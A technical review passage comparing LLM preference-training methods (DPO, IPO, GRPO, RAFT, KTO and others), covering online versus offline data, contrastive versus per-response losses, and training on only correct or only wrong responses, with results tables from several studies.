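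*ASymPO* (2026) identifies a further problem with old samples. Subtracting the group's average reward may make the rewards balance, but the loss multiplies each one by its response's log-probability under the current model. If the good and bad responses now have log-probabilities of very different sizes, their contributions to the loss no longer cancel, and training can become unstable.

### Training only on mistakes

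Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B online on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight responses per problem and training on either only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A high Pass@256 requires varied answers as well as accurate ones.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
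|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Training on mistakes alone nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and preserved the variety of answers. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, training on mistakes reached 94.0% on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9%, while training on successes did not improve the model.

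The identity makes this less surprising. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer sum to one, so raising the first is the same objective as lowering the second. With unlimited fresh samples, both kinds of training would produce the same update on average. The differences must come from the limited number of samples, from several updates on each batch, or from details such as averaging over tokens.

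Limited samples can explain the loss of variety. Suppose a model already solves a problem every time, using two equally good methods. Training only on mistakes changes nothing, because there are none, but training on successes reinforces whichever method appeared more often in the sample and makes it more likely to appear next time. Over many steps, chance alone can eliminate one of the methods. Zhu and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how varied they are, dropped rapidly when the model trained only on correct responses and stayed close to its original level when it trained only on wrong ones.

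Negative-only training depends on what the model has already learned, because it moves probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving mistakes more weight when the starting model is strong, as the Qwen models are. The kind of mistake may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 result that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

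### Training only on successes

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on correct responses can come close to GRPO. Their chosen-only method, RAFT, samples four responses per problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them before sampling again. RAFT++ adds importance sampling and clipping. They trained two models on problems from the Numina-Math collection and averaged 16 attempts per problem on three benchmarks:

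| Method | Uses wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | Not tested |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ scored 0.2 points below GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 below on Llama. Correcting for outdated samples improved RAFT by 3.8 points on Qwen, far more than the remaining gap to GRPO. Iterative DPO scored lowest of the trained models, but it ran on a different codebase, so its score is weak evidence against coupled losses.

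RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its entropy had dropped sharply by then, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' runs that trained only on correct responses. Allowing larger upward updates kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training without using any wrong responses, so push-down is not the only way to preserve variety.

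Training on some wrong responses was harmful. Plain REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, improved most when Xiong and colleagues removed the problems that the model got wrong in all four attempts. These problems give no information about which response is better, so lowering the probability of all four responses adds mostly noise. GRPO ignores such problems automatically, because every reward equals the group average. Xiong and colleagues consider this its main advantage over REINFORCE. Their explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group average from REINFORCE's rewards also gives these problems zero weight, and that variant did not improve the reward and moved further from the starting model.

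## Does contrast explain why offline training falls behind online training?

Contrast is probably not the main reason. When researchers at Google DeepMind trained only on the winning responses, online training still beat offline training on two of three tasks. But contrast did affect what offline training needed to catch up. Training only on winning responses caught up once it had the same responses as an online run, in any order, while training with IPO, a contrastive loss, usually had to use them soon after they were generated. Later experiments with DPO suggest that slightly old responses are good enough.

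### Measuring the gap

Online training would have an unfair advantage if it used extra human labels, so in their 2024 study of the gap, Tang and colleagues started both kinds of training from the same labelled pairs. They first trained a T5X model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences from four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat from Chat Arena. This model relabelled every pair and replaced human raters for the rest of the study.

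In the offline runs, a language model with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. In the online runs, a separate preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs. It then labelled new responses as the language model wrote them, and the language model trained on these with the same IPO loss. The online runs therefore got the judge's preferences indirectly, through a preference model that was smaller than the judge and made mistakes.

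Before preference training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on both responses of every pair, so the offline data resembled the model's own output. The standard run had 4,000 steps and a target margin of 5. For offline training, they also tried other learning rates, stronger regularisation, and runs of 20,000 steps. They kept the online settings fixed, but earlier work had already tuned those extensively for summarisation.

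They compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a higher win rate means less if the model changed more to reach it. This comparison ignores the extra computation that online training needs. The win rates were measured on 2,048 training prompts against a strong baseline, a model trained online with the 11-billion-parameter judge itself.

Online IPO had a higher peak win rate than offline IPO on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena. Both eventually over-optimised. Tang and colleagues present these results mainly as graphs, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

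### The same responses in a different order

An online run produces more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, because the model that writes them keeps changing. To test whether this variety explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved all the responses and labels from an online run and trained a new model on them. When the data was in its original order, the new model went through nearly the same updates as the online one and performed about as well. They then shuffled the data, which kept every response but meant that most no longer came from a model close to the one being trained.

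Shuffled online data improved offline IPO very little on most tasks except Chat Arena, where IPO came much closer to the online result. On the tasks tested, a small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, but more shuffling reduced it significantly.

Shuffling also moves some weak responses from the start of the online run to the end of the shuffled run, where they could undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore built another offline dataset in which the final online model wrote both responses in every pair. Training on this dataset with IPO improved the starting model only slightly, even though a much better model had written all the responses. Geng and colleagues later saw a similar failure when they trained Tülu with DPO on pairs in which both responses were far better than its own.

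### Training only on the winners

These experiments used IPO, so they could not separate the effect of old responses from that of the push-down term. Tang and colleagues repeated them with best-of-2, which is best-of-N training with two responses, whose chosen-only loss is −log π(y⁺|x). The paper omits the minus sign, and minimising the loss as printed would make the winners less likely, but the text makes clear that the method fine-tunes on them.

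| Data | IPO compared with online IPO | Best-of-2 compared with online best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, Chat Arena | Slightly worse | Similar, and slightly better at large KL divergences |
| Offline, other two tasks | Worse | Worse |
| Shuffled online, Chat Arena | Much closer than offline | Similar |
| Shuffled online, other two tasks | Still worse | Similar |

If contrast caused the gap, removing the term that pushes down the losing response should have closed it. The gap closed only on Chat Arena, where Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the winning responses may be enough. On the other two tasks, this method, called best-of-2, did not catch up with online training unless it was trained on responses from the online run. The order of those responses made little difference.

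A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's responses are good and a perfect judge picks the better of two. Offline training can raise the share of good responses to 19%. Four rounds of training, each on fresh samples, would raise it to 19%, 34%, 57% and 81%. If developers mixed the winners from all four rounds and trained a new model to reproduce them, 48% of its responses would be good. The new model benefits from the later winners regardless of their order. It falls short of 81%, but it has moved less from the starting model, and the experiment compared models at equal KL divergence.

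With IPO, the push-down term makes the order of the training data matter. Lowering fresh rejected responses leaves the average update unchanged at the start of training, but lowering old ones changes it. Early in a shuffled run, IPO may push down a good response from a much later model. Late in the run, it may push down a response the current model hardly ever writes, which can cause squeezing. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it separately.

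### Ranking pairs and writing responses

Offline IPO trains the model to rank the two responses in each pair, so Tang and colleagues checked whether models that ranked better also wrote better. They counted a pair as correctly ranked if the chosen response had the higher log-ratio. Offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the preference data correctly. Online models stayed just below 50%, about the same as guessing, yet they wrote better responses.

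Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with the win rate. A developer who tracks ranking accuracy because it takes little compute to measure could therefore pick the wrong checkpoint. The separate preference models were more accurate, at about 70% to 90% on their training data, perhaps because they take both responses as input together. None of the language models ranked its own samples significantly better than chance.

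The average log-probability of the winning responses fell in every run, and it fell furthest in offline training. Offline IPO often ranked a pair correctly by making the winner unlikely and the loser even less likely. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline IPO should not be thought of as ordinary fine-tuning with a contrast added, since fine-tuning would make the winners more likely.

Some of this fall was predictable, because the dataset resembled the starting model's own samples, which lose log-probability on average after any change to the model. The difference between online and offline training is more informative. Online training moves probability towards better responses that the model has just written, while offline IPO does not directly control where the lost probability goes.

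### Which offline responses help

Tang and colleagues also varied who wrote the two responses in the offline pairs, and used the large judge to label them all.

| Source of the two responses | Result with offline IPO |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, similar to two samples from the starting model | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and online model after 800 steps | About as good, with the order depending on the task |
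| Online model after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online model after 4,000 steps, for both | Worse |

Training worked well only when at least one of the two responses came from the starting model. Neither a larger difference in quality nor better responses helped by themselves. Offline data similar to the starting model's own responses give training a useful first step, much like the start of an online run, but become less relevant as the model changes.

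The gap also remained in language models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Larger models had higher peak win rates at similar KL divergences. On two of the three tasks, they came much closer to online performance when trained on shuffled online data. With ordinary offline data, the gap narrowed more slowly. This suggests that the order of the responses matters less in larger models, but the responses themselves still matter. Tang and colleagues kept the preference model at 770 million parameters throughout. They expect that a larger one would widen the gap by improving the online runs.

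### What the coverage theory proves

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues explain the gap through coverage, or how well the data represent the responses a trained model might give. They assume that the reference model writes both responses in each pair, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true rewards are bounded. They judge a model by its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, as in RLHF.

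The theory uses two versions of coverage:

- Global coverage means that no model training could produce gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference model.
- Local coverage sets such a limit only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is a very strong condition. If training could produce any distribution, one possible model would always give the reference model's rarest response. C would then have to be at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is 10^1000 in the earlier 200-token example.

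Song and colleagues prove that, with global coverage, DPO comes close to the best possible model if it has learned the rewards accurately. If ε is the average squared error of those rewards on the reference model's responses, the shortfall is at most a constant times C√ε. Without global coverage, neither DPO nor IPO has any guarantee, because some models fit the data well but have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, which makes their score minus infinity.

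For example, suppose the reference model assigns responses A and B a probability of 50% each and never produces C. If A and B both have a reward of 0 and β = 1, the ideal model is the reference model. Now suppose a trained model assigns 45.2% each to A and B and the remaining 9.5% to C. Its margin between A and B is still correct, and each of their log-ratios is wrong by only 0.1. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the reference model assigns C a probability of zero.

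Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is finite. If C had a reference probability of 10^−50, the KL divergence in the example would be about 10.6, which is still large even though the model ranks A and B perfectly.

Online reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it measures the KL penalty on the model's own responses. If the model starts to write C, the penalty rises. Song and colleagues also assume that the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The best model must score at least as well as the reference model, so its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 20. Local coverage is then enough for a guarantee of the same form. The constant in this guarantee is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller.

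The online method uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, so it differs from the offline method in its loss, its data and how it learns rewards. This comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of contrast. The theorem proves that bad models can fit the data, but not that training will produce them.

In theory, contrastive losses do have a weakness that best-of-2 lacks. Reproducing the winners of the reference model's own pairs can at most double any response's probability, which limits the KL divergence to log 2, or about 0.69, and leaves C with no probability. Contrast can therefore explain why offline DPO and IPO sometimes drift to responses outside the data. It does not explain the whole gap, because best-of-2 also fell behind online training.

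Song and colleagues tested whether fresh samples could limit this drift without changing the pairs. Their method, HyPO, trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled responses from the current model. They used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
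|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO kept DPO's push-down term and old pairs, so neither prevented the improvement. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO also raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 28.4% to 30.7%. But its win rates on summarisation were still lower than PPO's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore miss some benefits of online reinforcement learning, such as a reward model that generalises better.

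They also prove that shifting probability to responses outside the data can be useful. If a few known features of a response determine both its reward and how training changes its probability, DPO can make the best response more likely even when it is absent from the data, while making every response in the data less likely. Training can therefore be working well even if the winning responses become less likely, provided the model generalises correctly.

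### What online IPO converges to

Fresh samples can also change which model is ideal under a loss. If μ is the source of an offline dataset, IPO's ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) e^(p(y beats μ)/τ)

where p(y beats μ) is the probability that raters prefer y to a random response from μ. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied IPO with responses from the current model instead. The source μ is then the model itself, so the ideal model π must satisfy

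π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(p(y beats π)/τ)

They prove that this model is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models. Each player is rewarded for writing the preferred response and penalized for moving away from the reference model. At the equilibrium, neither player can improve its result by changing only its own responses.

The difference matters most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose raters always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the reference model produces each response a third of the time. Let τ = 0.1. If the offline data is 80% B, 10% A, and 10% C, the ideal offline model produces A 97% of the time because A beats B, the most common response in the data, even though C always beats A. Online IPO's ideal model produces each response a third of the time, and no response beats it more than half the time.

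Calandriello and colleagues also show that online IPO has the same average update as self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself. Their self-play method updates only one response in each pair and is not contrastive. As in the earlier calculation for fresh samples, contrast affects the noise in the updates but not their average.

Online DPO and online IPO do not generally have the same end point. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the solution to the RLHF objective is a stationary point of DPO whether the data are online or offline. In that case, online data does not change DPO's target, so any advantage of online training must come from the path of training or from limited data.

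A different target probably doesn't explain why offline IPO falls behind online IPO either. In theory, offline IPO should produce a model that beats the one that generated its training data. But when Tang and colleagues used data from their best online model, IPO barely improved on its starting point. They suggest that the theory failed because it assumes the data cover every possible response.

Contrastive losses were not consistently better than non-contrastive ones when Calandriello and colleagues compared several online methods on summarising articles, using T5X models with 770 million parameters and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against both online DPO and online SLiC, 79.1% against a standard policy-gradient method, and 62.1% against Nash-MD-PG, a non-contrastive method related to self-play. But Nash-MD-PG was nearly level with the other two contrastive methods,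 winning 48.0% of comparisons against DPO and 47.9% against SLiC.

Online IPO and DPO also significantly outperformed their offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the task greatly favoured online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries.

### Semi-online DPO

If slightly old responses are good enough, developers can save time by sampling in larger batches. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tested whether they are in 2025, using DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the semi-online runs, the copy of the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights every 5, 10 or 100 training steps.

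The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and general chat. The first three columns below show accuracy on mathematics problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test instruction-following. AlpacaEval 2 gives length-adjusted win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, and Arena-Hard uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
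| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The offline runs also used responses from the starting model, so their disadvantage came from old responses, not from another model's style. Updating the responses every 100 steps was enough to match online DPO in mathematics. In chat, training with that interval was too unstable, perhaps because one pass through the 1,000 training prompts took only 32 steps. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so differences between methods on that test mean little.

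The chat comparison is cleaner than the mathematics one because the reference model stayed fixed in all the DPO runs. In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs updated the reference model along with the responses, while the offline run kept it fixed. In chat, online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Some of this gain may reflect the reward model's bias toward long answers, although the researchers adjusted for length when they chose checkpoints.

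Changing the loss made less difference than refreshing the responses. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard. In mathematics, applying DPO to every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response made no substantial difference, and neither did combining this with GRPO. The chosen responses did not become much less likely in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, and adding a term to raise their probability did not help.

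*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* does not test whether contrast causes the gap between offline and online training, because GRPO ran only online and both GRPO and DPO lower the probability of worse responses. Mistral's 2026 report on Ministral 3 similarly found that online DPO matched human preferences better than offline DPO, but this comparison used only one type of loss, so it does not test the effect of contrast either.

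### Studies that varied the loss and the data together

The best-of-2 experiment is the most direct evidence because Tang and colleagues ran both a contrastive and a chosen-only loss on online, offline and shuffled online data. Tajwar and colleagues also varied both the loss and the data in 2024, and found that fresh samples and a push-down term each helped on some tasks. The other comparisons in this section changed only the data, only the online method, or several things at once.

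The 2024 results may not carry over to current reasoning models, which are much more capable and often learn from automatically checked answers. Xiong and colleagues found that, with fresh samples, training only on correct responses came within a point of GRPO. Repeating that comparison with fixed and semi-online responses would show whether old data harm GRPO more than they harm training only on correct responses.

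## Do losses on the difference give better models than losses on each response?

With fixed preference pairs, losses on the difference often give better models, but the size of the advantage depends on the model and the test. In a controlled comparison of eight losses on an 8-billion-parameter model, the four coupled losses beat the four separate ones by about 5 percentage points, though the two groups hardly differed on an easy summarisation task. In another comparison, separate losses did about as well as DPO on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers who ran the first comparison argue that separate losses waste training on how high the responses to a prompt score overall, which does not affect their ranking, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the advantage.

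### One procedure for eight losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four coupled losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four separate ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). Published results for these losses are hard to compare because the training procedures differ. ORPO and ASFT originally combined fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, starting from the pretrained model, while the other six start from a fine-tuned model.

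The researchers therefore split ORPO and ASFT into two stages as well. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. ASFT's rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%. Keeping the fine-tuning term in the second stage made both methods perform worse than their original versions.

They also added a coefficient β to ORPO and ASFT that scales the score inside the loss, as in DPO. In the main 8B experiment, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ASFT's win rate by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5. On summarisation, the gains were 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO. Without tuning β, the comparison would have made ASFT look much weaker than it is.

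For the main experiments, they fine-tuned two Llama models and Mistral 7B on 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained them on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B on 73,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models on 53,000 pairs of mathematics solutions. For nearly every loss and model, they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates and reported the best result.

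### What the comparison found

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates for the Llama models, win rates against reference summaries with GPT-4o as the judge, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Class | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
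| DPO | Coupled | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Coupled | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Coupled | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Coupled | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Separate | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Separate | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 91.8 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Separate | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 91.4 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
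| ASFT | Separate | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The advantage of coupled losses is clearest on Llama 8B, where the weakest coupled loss beat the strongest separate one by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval. For that model, the reported standard deviations on AlpacaEval are about 0.8 points, and the Arena-Hard confidence intervals extend 1.5 to 2 points either way. On Mistral 7B, every coupled loss also beat every separate one on both benchmarks, although SimPO's 23.1% on AlpacaEval was only slightly above Cal-DPO's 22.5%. On the 3B model, the two groups' AlpacaEval scores overlap. APO-Zero, a separate loss, produced the best summaries.

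In mathematics, the average gap between coupled and separate losses was 0.8 points at 7B and 1.5 points at 14B. At 7B, SimPO, a coupled loss, scored below two separate losses, Cal-DPO and ASFT, but at 14B every coupled loss scored above every separate one. Standard deviations over four random seeds were mostly below 0.5 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether such a clean split could be chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. On Llama 8B, the split into coupled and separate losses gave the largest difference of all 70 on four measures (p = 1/70, or 0.014). One was MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions scored by a different judge, Kimi K2.5. The test shows that the two groups differ but not that coupling is the reason, because any other feature that separates the same groups would give the same p-value.

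The uncertainty figures also leave out variation between training runs, because each setting was trained only once. To guard against lucky settings, the researchers averaged the results from the three best settings for each loss. On Llama 8B, the lowest average for a coupled loss was 25.7% and the highest for a separate loss was 22.8%.

The researchers also plotted win rates against KL divergence. On Llama 8B, the coupled losses reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On the 3B model, neither type of loss was clearly better at summarisation or general instruction-following. The researchers report these results only as graphs, so the advantage at equal KL divergence is less certain than the advantage in peak scores.

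The amount of fine-tuning before preference training also mattered. Most losses reached at least 95% of their full score when the model was first fine-tuned on only 5–10% of UltraChat. The coupled losses generally scored higher than the others when that share was above 5%. At 3%, ASFT scored higher than ORPO and SimPO but not DPO or IPO.

### The prompt-bias explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, their term for the average score of the responses to a prompt. For DPO, the score is the log-ratio.

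Suppose that, with β = 1, a model ranks a pair correctly, giving the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. DPO's loss is −log σ(3 − 1) = 0.13. Subtracting 2 from both scores doesn't change this loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. The partition function cancels for the same reason.

ASFT's form of separate loss is −log σ(s⁺) − log σ(−s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. It equals 1.36 for this pair, and subtracting 2 from both scores lowers it to 0.63. Training therefore pushes the scores down together even though the ranking is already correct. The weight is 0.73 on the rejected response and 0.05 on the chosen one, so most of the update goes into lowering the rejected score until it is negative.

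The hypothesis is that removing this bias uses up capacity that the model could otherwise spend on pairs it still ranks wrongly. This would make the gap depend on difficulty:

- On hard tasks, the model has too little capacity to remove the bias, so both classes perform similarly.
- On tasks of intermediate difficulty, a separate loss spends capacity on the bias and leaves too little for difficult pairs.
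- On easy tasks, the model has enough capacity for both.

The researchers place Llama 3B on UltraFeedback in the hard group, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback in the intermediate group, and summarisation in the easy group.

### A small test with artificial prompts

To test the hypothesis, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny neural networks to rank pairs of numbers. Each "prompt" was a random number between 0 and 1, and each of its two "responses" had a quality score. The better response was almost always the one with the higher score. The two scores were centred on zero, such as 0.2 and −0.2. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both scores whenever the prompt was below 0.5, which would change this pair to 1.1 and 0.7.

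Each network had one to eight hidden units and received the prompt and one response's number. For each setting, the researchers averaged 1,000 runs and measured ranking accuracy on new pairs. They also measured how much of the variation in the network's scores came from differences between prompts.

Without the added bias, all the losses had the same accuracy at every network size. With it, the separate losses removed more of the variation between prompts. The accuracies overlapped at one hidden unit, the coupled losses were more accurate at three, and the accuracies converged above four. These results match what the hypothesis predicts.

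But the task makes the bias irrelevant by design. A network can rank every pair correctly by copying the response's number, which takes one hidden unit. With a separate loss, it must also learn to subtract 0.9 for half of the prompts. The experiment shows that this extra step can reduce accuracy in a very small network, but it doesn't show that the same happens in a model with 8 billion parameters. A large model is more likely to be short of training steps than of parameters.

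Better ranking also need not mean better writing, as Tang and colleagues found in their offline experiments.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured prompt bias in the trained language models. The bias was higher with coupled losses on Llama 8B, as predicted, but the results for the 3B model were mixed.

### Difficulty or the limits of the tests

A gap that appears only at intermediate difficulty could also come from the benchmarks. If nearly all models pass a test, or nearly all fail it, the test can't distinguish good training methods from bad ones. We can check for this in the 14B mathematics results, because the same trained models took all six tests. The table shows averages for four of the tests, calculated from the published scores.

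| Benchmark | Coupled losses | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| AMC23 | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The gap is large on tests of medium difficulty and almost disappears on the easiest and hardest ones. The models have the same capacity and training data in every row, so the choice of test alone can produce this pattern.

The 3B results also fit the capacity explanation better on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, the separate losses improved on the fine-tuned model by only 8% less than the coupled ones at 3B, compared with 29% less at 8B. But on Arena-Hard, every coupled loss beat every separate one at 3B too, by an average of 1.4 points. The fine-tuned model scored 1.4% and the best score was only 6.8%, so the separate losses' improvement was at least a quarter smaller. At 8B it was 28% smaller, so the relative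 advantage of coupling on Arena-Hard was about the same at both sizes.

### How different the tuned losses were

The best values of β for the separate losses were very small, which makes their updates more like DPO's than their formulas suggest. Suppose that training has changed the log-ratio of the chosen response to −100 and that of the rejected one to −200. These numbers are only an illustration. With the β values that worked best on Llama 8B, the update weights would be:

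| Loss | Best β | Chosen weight, % of its starting value | Rejected weight, % of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 85 | 85 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 80 | 80 |
| APO-Zero | 0.003 | 98 | 92 |
| NCA | 0.0003 | 104 | 97 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.0003 | 106 | 88 |

(The β for IPO is the coefficient called τ earlier, so its target margin is 500.)

For each of the separate losses, the two weights are still within 20% of each other, so the pressure to raise or lower both scores together is fairly weak. The coupled losses also make smaller updates on a pair once its margin is large. They may do better because they concentrate on pairs that the model has not yet learned, even if prompt bias is very easy to remove. Gorbatovski and colleagues mention that separate losses keep pushing on easy pairs, but they don't test the effect of this separately from that of the bias.

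At β = 0.0003, the DPO term contributes only 0.5 out of Cal-DPO's total initial weight of about 3,334, so in these runs Cal-DPO belongs with the losses applied to each response separately.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The tuning was unequal, but it didn't obviously favour the coupled losses. The researchers tried only one learning rate for SimPO on Llama 8B, and skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO. A more serious problem is that many of the best settings were at the edge of the range tried. On Llama 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate, and DPO and IPO at the highest. A wider search might have improved either group.

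The losses also differ in length normalisation, as SimPO, ORPO and ASFT average log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, while the other five sum them. ORPO and ASFT are the fairest pair to compare, because they use the same normalised score and differ only in whether they subtract one response's score from the other's. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher than ASFT on Llama 8B, but only 0.04 points higher on the 3B model.

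Gorbatovski and colleagues made two more matched comparisons on mathematics, using scores from AlphaPO and from a forward-KL version of DPO:

| Score | Model | Coupled | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| AlphaPO | Qwen2.5-14B | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| Forward KL | Qwen2.5-14B | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The coupled version did better each time, but these scores put the separate version at a disadvantage. The separate loss pushes the chosen response's score above zero and the rejected one's below zero. But the forward-KL score is always negative, and the AlphaPO score cannot be positive at the settings that worked best. A coupled loss doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

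### A comparison in which KTO kept up with DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models on pairs of their own solutions to GSM8K problems, using the same code, learning rate and number of epochs for every offline loss. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, with KTO as the loss on each response.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
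| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |

KTO was level with DPO at 0.5B and slightly ahead at 1.5B and 3B, although these leads are within the variation between runs. At 7B, DPO was almost 4 points ahead. That lead is larger than we would expect from the choice of 1,319 test questions alone, but each 7B score is in effect from a single training run, because an error in the code made runs with different random seeds identical.

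Formatting may also explain part of the 7B lead. An answer on GSM8K counts only if the model writes it in the expected format, and Li found that SimPO followed the format best at 7B, then DPO, IPO and KTO. The 3B scores are low for the same reason. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% when other formats were allowed. On the harder MATH benchmark, the 1.5B models trained with KTO and DPO scored 26.6% and 26.5%.

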